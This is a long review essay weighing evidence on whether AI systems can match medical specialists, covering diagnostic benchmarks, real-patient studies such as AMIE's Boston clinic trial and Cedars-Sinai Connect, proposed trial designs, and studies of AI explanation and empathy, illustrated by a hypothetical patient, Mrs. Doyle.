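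The first AMIE mostly dealt with diagnosis. Its successor manages a disease over several visits, and it is in management that Mrs. Doyle's specialties conflict. Google's researchers compared it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 multi-visit scenarios. Specialist graders rated its management reasoning at least as good as the physicians', and its choices of treatments and tests as more precise. The scenarios followed British clinical guidelines, which AMIE could consult while it planned. Giving it the guidelines is sensible, but they usually address one disease at a time, and following the advice for Mrs. Doyle's heart can harm her kidneys.

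In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models with physicians in six experiments. On cases about what to do next for a patient, the AI scored 89% and the physicians 34%. On diagnostic reasoning cases, the AI scored 97% and the physicians 74%. The experiment closest to practice used the records of 76 randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. The AI and attending physicians gave second opinions at three stages: triage (the first quick assessment on arrival), first contact with a physician, and admission to the hospital. Two other physicians graded the opinions without knowing which came from the AI.

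*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the physicians at every stage, with its largest lead at triage, when the least information was available. At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), against 55.3% (42 patients) for one of the physicians. The nine-patient difference is encouraging for AI but could be partly luck, and it is far smaller than the leads on the journal puzzles.

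Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that the team hadn't preprocessed the records, so these were not quite prepared cases. Still, a record contains only what a nurse or physician noticed and thought worth writing down. Rodman, who also wrote the commentary on accountability with Andrew Parsons, told Narang that language models are good at combining information a physician has curated and at collecting information from a patient in conversation. He thinks they are poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient and calling other people. The patients and tasks came from internal and emergency medicine, so the study covers only part of what specialists know.

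The study also had null results, which received much less attention. In their 2024 preprint, Brodeur and colleagues reported that o1-preview was no better than the older GPT-4 at estimating how likely a disease was before and after a test, or at including the dangerous diagnoses that a physician must not miss at triage. For Mrs. Doyle, these skills may matter as much as naming heart failure, because the decision to give her contrast dye depends on whether the chance of a clot in her lung is nearer 2% or 20%.

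### General models against tools built for medicine

In a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 outscored OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built only for medicine that clinicians use to look up evidence. The test combined medical exam questions with health conversations that graders marked against physicians' criteria. The result suggests that specializing does not help AI the way it helps people.

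Medicine has specialists partly because a person who spends ten years on kidneys can't spend them on hearts. A developer that trains a model on both doesn't face quite the same choice, and what the model learns about one may help it with the other. The result suggests that AI gains little from specializing, and that a company with enough computing power can more than make up for the difference.

I wouldn't conclude much more than that. The tools that lost specialize in medicine as a whole, and the comparison didn't include a model specialized only in nephrology. The tools also find and cite published evidence, which is a different task from passing exams, and a physician may reasonably prefer a slightly worse answer that she can check in a minute.

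### Where the models do badly

The results that count against AI mostly concern how it reaches an answer. Arya Rao and colleagues gave 21 language models 29 published cases in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms and adding the examination and laboratory results later. Given all the facts, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. But every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The researchers gave the models the next set of facts even after these failures, whereas a real patient's physician has to obtain those facts.

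This seems to contradict Brodeur and colleagues, whose model had its biggest lead at triage, but the two studies set different tasks. A list can contain the right diagnosis and still be bad because it omits a dangerous one. If an AI ranks heart failure first in cases like Mrs. Doyle's but leaves out the clot, it will usually be right, but occasionally a patient will die. MAI-DxO tracks only three conditions, which could have the same effect.

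The 80% figure also sounds worse than it probably is. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) explains that the researchers' overall score is the area of a five-cornered shape, with one corner for each domain of clinical reasoning, so that one bad domain drags down the whole. Suppose a perfect model scores 100%. A model that got 20% on differential diagnosis and everything else right would then score

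$$\frac{0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2}{5} = 68\%.$$

GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 78%, which they could not have done with less than 45% on differential diagnosis. Most likely, a list with one omission counted as a failure in the first figure but earned partial credit in the second. Medical students graded the answers against the MSD Manual, a standard reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The study didn't test physicians, but I suspect many of their lists would have failed too.

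NOHARM, a benchmark from late 2025, measures how much harm language models' medical advice could do. It uses 100 real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists in 10 fields, and experts rated the potential harm of each possible piece of advice. Of the 31 models tested, the worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. A model's scores on standard medical benchmarks only moderately predicted its safety.

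The best models in NOHARM gave safer advice than generalist physicians did, though the study is often cited against medical AI. Its questions are the ones that generalists refer to specialists, so it is also among the better evidence that one system can combine specialties. It supports using a good model rather than any model, and it shows why a high diagnostic score isn't enough to identify one.

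A stress test of multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, raises doubts about their test scores. In this study, also published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers removed the images from questions that supposedly depended on them. Leading models often still chose the right answer, which means they were using clues in the wording. They also changed their answers after trivial changes to the question, and gave convincing explanations for wrong conclusions. Mrs. Doyle's ultrasound won't come with answer choices, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that AI could read it. Radiology, pathology and dermatology depend on images, but MAI-DxO and o1 worked from text in the studies described here. The evidence that AI can match specialists is therefore weakest in some of the fields where people most expect it to take over.

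### Older models and confident guesses

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026. The table shows roughly how long before November 2026 each tested model was released.

| Test | Model tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, first version | PaLM 2 | 42 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview | 26 |
| MAI-DxO, 2025 version | o3 | 19 |
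| MAI-DxO, *Science* version | GPT-5 | 15 |
| Rao and colleagues | 21 models, the newest from late 2025 | 11 |

The delay affects both sides of the argument. Emanuel and colleagues are right that old models make AI look weaker than it is, and the same applies to the failures that Rao and colleagues found. In their study, newer models generally did better than older ones. Rerunning the tests would be cheap, since Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case. The delay comes from recruiting physicians and getting papers published.

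However, newer models don't improve in every way. A good specialist admits when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this in models by asking questions on many subjects, including health, and counting how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

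These rates apply only to questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer about 12 times. At 4%, the second gives about one wrong answer and declines about 29 times. A test of diagnosis that counts only correct answers would give them the same score. A clinic that wanted AI to pass its hard cases to a physician should much prefer the second, because the first would often give a wrong answer instead of passing the case on.

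The questions test recall of facts. We shouldn't assume that a model is more careful about a patient than about trivia, though it might be. The range from 4% to 59% suggests that guessing depends on how developers train a model, and that they could reduce it if buyers asked.

### A fair test across specialties

To find out whether one system can match many specialists, researchers would have to compare it with specialists in each field. Nephrologists would attempt the kidney cases and cardiologists the heart cases, with the books, websites and software they normally use. The researchers would report each field separately, because a system could score 83% overall and still be dangerous in one field.

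That takes far more cases than anyone has used. To have a good (80%) chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual level of statistical significance, each side needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. If specialists are right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, this comes to about 290 cases per field, or 2,900 for ten fields. Giving both sides the same cases would reduce the number somewhat. MAI-DxO's whole set of journal cases had 304.

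The cases would have to be unpublished, so that neither a model nor a physician with a search engine could look up the answer. They should also include ordinary patients and some with nothing seriously wrong. Otherwise, a system that always suggests a rare disease would score well, even though it would send healthy people for biopsies if used in a clinic.

Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests should judge a system's reasoning, the safety of its steps and its use of resources as well as its final answer. For a test across specialties, that would mean grading the first differential diagnosis before later facts arrive, counting harmful omissions, and giving credit for "I don't know" when it is the right answer.

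Cases like Mrs. Doyle's need a separate comparison, because combining specialties should help most when diseases interact. One group of cases would go to a single AI system, a second to a cardiologist, a nephrologist and an endocrinologist who could talk to one another, and a third to the same three specialists working from separate notes, as they often do now. If the AI beat the specialists working separately but not the ones who could talk, its advantage would come from avoiding handovers, and a hospital might get much of the same benefit by putting three doctors on a call. If it beat both groups, the specialists' greater depth in their own fields would no longer be a reason to divide the reasoning among them.

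## Whether the results hold with real patients and real records

Most comparisons of AI with physicians use prepared cases, in which a person has already sorted out the facts. The AI doesn't have to find out what is true, which critics consider much of what makes medicine difficult. A system could beat specialists on every prepared case and still do badly with patients who leave things out and records that contain mistakes.

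Few studies have tested language models on the harder task of working with real patients and real records. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models published up to early 2024, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. A later review covered 4,609 studies up to late 2025 and found just 19 prospective randomized trials with real-world data.

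### What preparing a case involves

A written version of Mrs. Doyle's case might describe a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and moderate kidney disease who takes ibuprofen, has been breathless on the stairs for three weeks, sleeps on three pillows and has swollen shins. Any leading model would probably list heart failure as the most likely diagnosis and warn against the ibuprofen.

But someone had to write that description, and it includes the ibuprofen and the swelling only because her physician asked twice about painkillers and pressed on her shin. It leaves out the new mattress, which she talked about for longer than the pillows. By the time a case is written up, most of the irrelevant facts are gone and the remaining ones point toward the answer.

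Mrs. Doyle's record needs checking too. Suppose that in 2014 a doctor wondered whether she had asthma and gave her an inhaler, which didn't help. Nobody confirmed the diagnosis, but "asthma" has been in every note since, because each clinician copied the previous list. An AI that relied on the record would wrongly attribute her breathlessness to asthma.

A reader's comment under Prasad's post on the *JAMA* essay describes old diagnoses that spread through records in this way. It also cites an experiment in which researchers planted a false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. Physicians also believe wrong records, which is why Mrs. Doyle's asthma diagnosis lasted so long. A physician or an AI could ask her whether the inhaler ever helped, but the AI would first have to doubt the note.

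Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, think current models are bad at detecting missing information. They cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the patient history to a fifth of its full content. The share of cases in which models identified that there was too little information to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and their differential diagnoses did not widen. Because the patients were simulated, the test does not show how often this weakness would harm real patients.

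If the objection is right, it also weakens the claim that physicians make AI worse, because a physician reviewing the AI's plan in a clinic might find out that Mrs. Doyle never had asthma.

In an early test, models made fewer correct diagnoses when they had to gather the facts themselves. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The models started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans. Three models got between 45.5% and 54.9% of the diagnoses right, 11 to 13 percentage points lower than when they had all the information from the start. They often failed to identify whether a blood result was above or below the normal range printed next to it.

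That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, and data rules kept the researchers from testing GPT-4. MAI-DxO also has to request its findings, and it gets about four in five cases right on a much harder set. Current systems can evidently decide which test to order. But in both studies, the answers depended on a file that clinicians had already written.

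### The Oxford study and the dispute over it

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well language models help when a layperson has to supply the facts. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in a scenario, name the conditions that might explain it, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

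Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

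Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, and when they missed one, it was often because participants hadn't told them enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added any more symptoms. About half of the participants who had seen a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

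Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study" in the reply that Wachter published. They object mainly that the participants weren't ill. They argue that a participant who read that the patient had the worst headache of his life might tell the chatbot only about a bad headache. Someone who really had that headache would say it was the worst of his life and would repeat it when asked. In their view, the study shows only that laypeople should not act as intermediaries between patients and AI.

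The study's critics are right that its participants were pretending to be patients, which is how StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) describes them. Some of the study's supporters get this wrong. Sivanathan and colleagues, for example, write that users conveyed "their own problem." Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms such as a headache, so they had less reason to describe them carefully than a patient frightened by real ones.

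But the participants had a page containing the relevant facts, which real patients don't have. Mrs. Doyle has to pick those facts out of everything that has happened to her lately, and she doesn't know that ibuprofen matters. The invented cases can't easily explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one, because both groups worked from them. Nor do they explain why participants ignored correct suggestions. However, an AI that could order the next test itself would depend less on the patient to choose among its suggestions.

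Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer to cite AMIE's high ratings for taking histories in simulated consultations, but this evidence has a similar flaw because the patients were actors, who also described illnesses they didn't have. Trained actors relay a script more faithfully than members of the public do, which makes them easier to interview than the Oxford participants or Mrs. Doyle. Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients got better results than the people had, and their scores predicted the human scores poorly or not at all.

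A better reason to discount the study is that its participants used models from 2024 and largely led the conversations themselves. It therefore doesn't show how well a current system designed to interview patients would do.

### Letting the AI ask the questions

Google researchers tested such an interview on people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot. All five used Google's Gemini, but with different instructions. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when a symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions but had to continue for a minimum number of turns.

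The four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led chat. An answer counted as correct if the diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The standard questions (77.5%) did slightly better than the chatbot's own (72.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. So a chatbot that routinely asks about painkillers is more likely to find out about Mrs. Doyle's ibuprofen than one that waits for her to mention it. These results support Emanuel's view that AI can ask the questions, and suggest that the Oxford participants did badly partly because the models left too much to them.

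Physicians who read the same conversations listed the correct diagnosis less often than the AI did. When only one of the two lists contained it, that list was the AI's about 72% of the time. In a reversal of the usual roles, the AI had gathered the facts and the physicians received a prepared case. They couldn't ask their own questions or look at the patient, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have done in a clinic.

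The correct diagnoses are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers relied on what participants said a clinician had told them. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis. Some of them may have known it before the chat and described their symptoms accordingly. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because random assignment should have spread such people evenly.

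### Real visits to an online clinic

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence comes from a working clinic. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care service in the United States. The service is a joint venture between the Cedars-Sinai health system and K Health, which developed the AI and paid for the study.

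Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat that took roughly five minutes. The AI combined machine-learning models with medical rules and was not a language model. It used the answers and the patient's health record to suggest a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decisions.

Experienced physicians later read the chat answers and the transcript of each visit and graded each plan as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. For example, prescribing an antibiotic for a viral infection counted as inadequate, and failing to send an apparently urgent case to the emergency department counted as potentially harmful. At least two of them graded each case, and a third joined when their grades were far apart. They graded all 199 visits in which the AI and the treating physician disagreed and a sample of the 262 in which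 the two agreed.

The judges rated the AI's plan optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physician's in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's plans and 4.6% of the physicians' as potentially harmful. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that AI alone, using facts it had gathered itself, beat hybrid care on real patients.

The study supports that conclusion less well than the researchers suggest. Physicians had to scroll down to find the AI's advice, and nobody knows how many did, so physicians may have been working alone in much of what looks like hybrid care. The judges knew which plan came from the AI, and some of them were K Health employees. Shahriar, a physician, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that over half of the disputed visits needed a third judge, which is a lot of disagreement about problems as routine as coughs and bladder infections.

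The researchers also chose the visits in ways that favored the AI. They included only complaints for which it had already proved accurate, and they dropped 133 visits (21% of those with complete records) in which it had withheld its advice because it was unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. The comparison therefore covers only the easier patients, although withholding advice in such cases is reasonable and a clinic could send those patients to a physician. Sivanathan and colleagues found the same problem in a study of an autonomous primary care system, whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure excludes encounters in which the system's confidence was low, where the diagnoses matched 87.0% of the time.

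The AI's lead at Cedars-Sinai came largely from urinary complaints, which made up only about a fifth of the visits but accounted for roughly two-thirds of its net advantage. For these complaints, the judges preferred the AI's plan in 40.8% of visits and the physician's in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were much closer, at 15.9% and 11.7%. A common criticism of the physicians was that they had treated patients without ordering the recommended tests, such as a urine culture. As with the Beers list, the AI seems to have been more consistent in doing what physicians already know they should do.

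The physicians were better than the AI at handling changes in a patient's account. Some patients told the physician something on video that they had left out of the chat, or contradicted what they had typed about being short of breath. In one case, the AI overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who was coughing at night and breathless when lying flat. Mrs. Doyle's three pillows suggest that she is also breathless when lying flat.

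### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026). Peter Brodeur also led the comparison of o1 with physicians. At a primary care practice in Boston, 100 patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat before an urgent care appointment. AMIE gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, and their clinicians could read the conversation beforehand.

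Mrs. Doyle might not have qualified for the study. Patients needed a single main complaint that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency. The study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and participants needed English as their primary language and a computer rather than a phone. Just over half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made most of the clinic's urgent care visits. Despite this screening, two patients had to drop out during the chat because they turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, and their charts had listed a different reason for the visit.

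In the study, which *The Lancet* published in October 2026, a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but no physician had to. In three conversations the physician added or corrected something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six such conversations. The study had only 100 patients, none of them an emergency, so the absence of safety stops is reassuring about ordinary complaints but is almost no evidence about rare disasters. If a dangerous error occurred in one of every 50 conversations on average, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none in 100.

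Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers used the charts to determine the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had attended. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, in the top three in 75% and at the top in 56%. It is unfair to treat the 56% as a collapse from AMIE's success with actors, as the reader who commented on Prasad's post does, because the study gives no such figure for the physicians, and a first guess made before any examination or test is often wrong. But the 90% may be a little high, because in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgment of clinicians who may have read AMIE's list.

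Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

AMIE had been clearly ahead in the simulated consultations, but here it was at best level with the physicians, partly because they no longer had to type. They could also examine the patient, open the record and read what AMIE had found out, while AMIE had only the chat. The study therefore compared AI alone with something close to hybrid care. Emanuel could reasonably say that AMIE did well to come so close with so much less information. Wachter could reply that physicians are there to get the missing information, and that having it probably explains why their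 plans were easier to carry out. For example, an AI that suspected several diseases in Mrs. Doyle would order tests for all of them, while a physician who had felt the dent in her shin could start with the ultrasound.

A sample of 98 is too small to show that two kinds of care are equally good, and the study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE. Google's announcement, Schaekermann (2026), is titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, which is a strong claim for a study with no comparison group.

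### Whether patients get healthier

These studies judged diagnoses and plans, which Ranji would call processes. Very few trials have measured outcomes.

One of the first studies was small and narrow. In 2023, Nayak and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* on 32 people with type 2 diabetes who needed their daily insulin adjusted. Half used a voice assistant at home that asked for their blood sugar readings and changed the dose according to a protocol. They typically reached the right dose in 15 days, while most of those in usual care had not reached it after eight weeks. The AI group benefited from having the assistant manage their treatment, but clinicians had already made the diagnosis, chosen the drug and set the rules, and the assistant needed only glucose meter readings from the patient.

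The evidence on broader care is less encouraging. The Kenyan trial, which used GPT-4o, found no significant drop in treatment failures within 14 days (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*). Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where the AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases but included an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters, though follow-up found no patient who had been hurt. Neither study tested AI alone.

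In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, from October 2026, some of the 802 American participants received an AI agent that helped them prepare for an appointment. The agent gathered the background, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions. Of the patients with the agent who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared, significantly more than in the control group. Clinicians also rated the agent's sessions higher, but their ratings had no significant correlation with the patients' own. So when physicians grade transcripts in other studies, high ratings may not mean that the conversations helped patients. The researchers leave health outcomes to future studies.

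As of late 2026, no published randomized trial seems to have compared AI alone with physicians on health outcomes for patients who arrive without a diagnosis.

### The trial that would settle it

Such a trial would enroll patients when they first contact a clinic, before anyone has sorted them. It would include people with several complaints, people with only a phone, and people with messy records. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the usual comparisons: physicians against AI, physicians with and without AI, and AI with and without physicians. Randomly assigning patients to a physician alone, a physician with AI, or AI alone would allow all three comparisons.

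In the AI group, the AI would interview the patient, read the record as it stands and decide what to do, while nurses did the examinations and tests it ordered. A physician would watch for danger, as in Boston, but the researchers would count every intervention against the AI. The analysis would keep patients in the AI group even if the AI passed them to a physician. Otherwise the trial would repeat the weakness of the Cedars-Sinai study by comparing the groups only on patients who were easy for the AI.

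According to the primer, the outcomes that matter most, such as death, have many causes besides the AI, while outcomes that are easy to trace to the AI tend to matter less. Measuring harmful missed or delayed diagnoses within three months is a reasonable compromise, provided the people judging the cases don't know who treated the patient. The researchers should also record hospital stays, deaths and whether people like Mrs. Doyle can climb their stairs again.

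The trial would have to be large. Suppose the AI's true rate of diagnostic error is the 2.4% of visits that Singh and colleagues' data imply for physicians, and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing that it is no more than half a percentage point worse. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 0.024 \times 0.976}{0.005^2} \approx 14{,}700$$

patients, or 44,000 in all. If the trial counted only harmful errors, which are rarer, it would need a smaller margin and probably even more patients. SymptomAI enrolled nearly 14,000 people in ten months, so recruiting is possible, but following them up and checking their charts would cost far more than a chat in an app.

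A smaller study inside the trial could test the prepared-case objection directly. For a few hundred patients in the AI group, a physician would also take a history, examine the patient and correct the record. The researchers would then run the same AI twice on each patient, once with the facts it had gathered itself and once with the physician's. A pharmacist could visit some patients at home and compare the AI's and the physician's drug lists with the drugs kept there.

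If the AI did about equally well with either set of facts, the objection would fail, and Wachter would have to base his argument on the other things physicians do. If it did much better with the physician's facts, its scores on prepared cases would partly reflect physicians' work, which a clinic would lose if it removed the physicians.

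## Whether AI can communicate with patients and earn their trust

Even with a correct diagnosis, the fluid in Mrs. Doyle's lungs won't clear if she never collects her prescription. Somebody has to convince her that "heart failure" doesn't mean her heart is about to stop, and give her a reason to take the new drug despite her sister's bad experience.

A good conversation can give a patient a clear explanation, empathy (words that recognize how she feels), the belief that someone cares what happens to her, and a good reason to trust the advice, namely that whoever gives it is competent and on her side. People who argue about AI and bedside manner often treat these four things as one. A chatbot might supply one without the others. For example, it could explain heart failure perfectly but coldly, or comfort her while getting the dose wrong.

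### Clear explanation

Researchers often judge explanations with a readability formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

Heart failure can be explained to a patient at about a grade 3 reading level: "Your heart is not about to stop. It is pumping too weakly, so fluid backs up into your lungs." The sentence "Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction indicates diminished ventricular contractility and consequent pulmonary congestion" has a grade 21 reading level.

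Judged by reading grade level, large models by default explain things less clearly than physicians do. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5 and Claude wrote at up to about grade 17, while physicians wrote at about grade 12. Asking for empathy lowered GPT-5's level by as much as seven grades, so the difficult prose seems to be a default that instructions can change.

The formula doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. "Your heart is about to stop" scores slightly better than "Your heart is not about to stop." Testing what patients have understood is more useful. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of pathology reports that GPT-4 had simplified. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time. AI can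 evidently write a clear explanation, but noticing that a patient has misunderstood one is a different skill and is harder to test in writing.

### Empathy in writing

Much of chatbots' reputation for empathy comes from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, who had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that physicians had already answered on a public Reddit forum. According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, health professionals who didn't know who had written each reply preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

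Later studies mostly agree. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots beat clinicians on empathy in 13 of them, and dermatologists won the other two. The average lead was 0.87 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply then beats a randomly chosen human one with probability

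$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.87}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.73,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Much of this lead probably comes from physicians having less time. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, asked trained coders to rate how rushed 65 of the replies that Ayers and colleagues had collected seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. A physician who answers strangers for free between other jobs will be brief, while a chatbot can write three considerate paragraphs in seconds. In one study of questions about plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full-length replies scored higher than clinicians' replies on empathy, but its short replies did not score significantly higher.

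The measurements are also weak. Only one of the 15 studies used a validated empathy scale, and in that study ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50. No study asked the people who had sent the questions to rate the replies. Only two studies had clinicians answer their own patients with access to the records, and ChatGPT scored higher than the clinicians in one of them and lower in the other.

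Some hospitals have tried using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that raters often liked the drafts, but that clinicians in real pilots seldom used them and almost always edited the ones they did use. The clinicians presumably knew things about the patient that the drafts had left out.

### Empathy in conversation

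The result reversed when Google researchers used spoken conversation instead of typed chat. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AI co-clinician in 120 simulated telehealth visits. Ten medical residents acted as patients in 20 outpatient cases over a video link and graded each visit immediately afterward.

Each of four arms had 30 visits. Three primary care physicians handled the visits in one arm, and AI co-clinician handled those in another. AI co-clinician consists of two agents built on Gemini. The "Talker" speaks with the patient, while the slower "Clinical Planner" tracks the diagnosis and directs the Talker's next questions. The third arm tested the Talker without the planner, and the fourth tested OpenAI's voice model, GPT-Realtime.

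| Score out of 100 | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime | Talker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 84 | 73 | 36 | 23 |
| Clarity | 96 | 83 | 57 | 56 |
| Empathy | 93 | 73 | 60 | 59 |
| Checking the patient's understanding | 93 | 64 | 39 | 31 |
| Past medical history | 93 | 39 | 13 | 10 |

These scores are 1-to-5 ratings rescaled to 0–100, not shares of correct answers. The 84 and 73 for differential diagnosis correspond to average ratings of about 4.4 and 3.9. The physicians were moderately ahead on diagnosis and further ahead on empathy and on checking that the patient had understood. They were furthest ahead on the past medical history, even though Google's earlier system AMIE had beaten physicians at taking histories when both had to type.

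A chatbot loses several of its advantages in spoken conversation. Physicians can speak at their normal pace and respond to a catch in the patient's voice, while the AI has to reply almost at once, without time to reason at length. Google therefore divided the work between two agents, one of them a planner. The planner helped a great deal with diagnosis but less with empathy, the only one of 14 general measures on which AI co-clinician did not significantly outperform GPT-Realtime.

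The medium may not explain the whole difference, though. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, and in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, believing that a physician had written a reply raised its empathy rating by about 0.3 points out of 5. The gap between the physicians and AI co-clinician is 0.8 points, so the residents' beliefs could account for perhaps a third of it. The residents never saw the physicians' faces, so facial expressions can't explain any of the gap. Two residents who acted the same case also agreed only moderately on empathy, and not at all on how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns.

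The three physicians worked at academic hospitals and knew that researchers were comparing them with AI, so they probably performed at their best. But Shah and colleagues think the simulation may have made the AI look too good, because real patients in AMIE's clinic study rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had. To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers would have to test the same physicians and AI on the same cases in both text and speech.

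### Knowing that it is a machine

Mrs. Doyle might find a reply kind and still not believe that anyone cares about her. Researchers study this belief by showing people the same words and changing only the stated author.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested how 2,280 people judged advice on matters such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. Readers rated the advice as less empathetic and less reliable if they thought AI had written it, and they were less willing to follow it. Their beliefs about AI involvement made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand.

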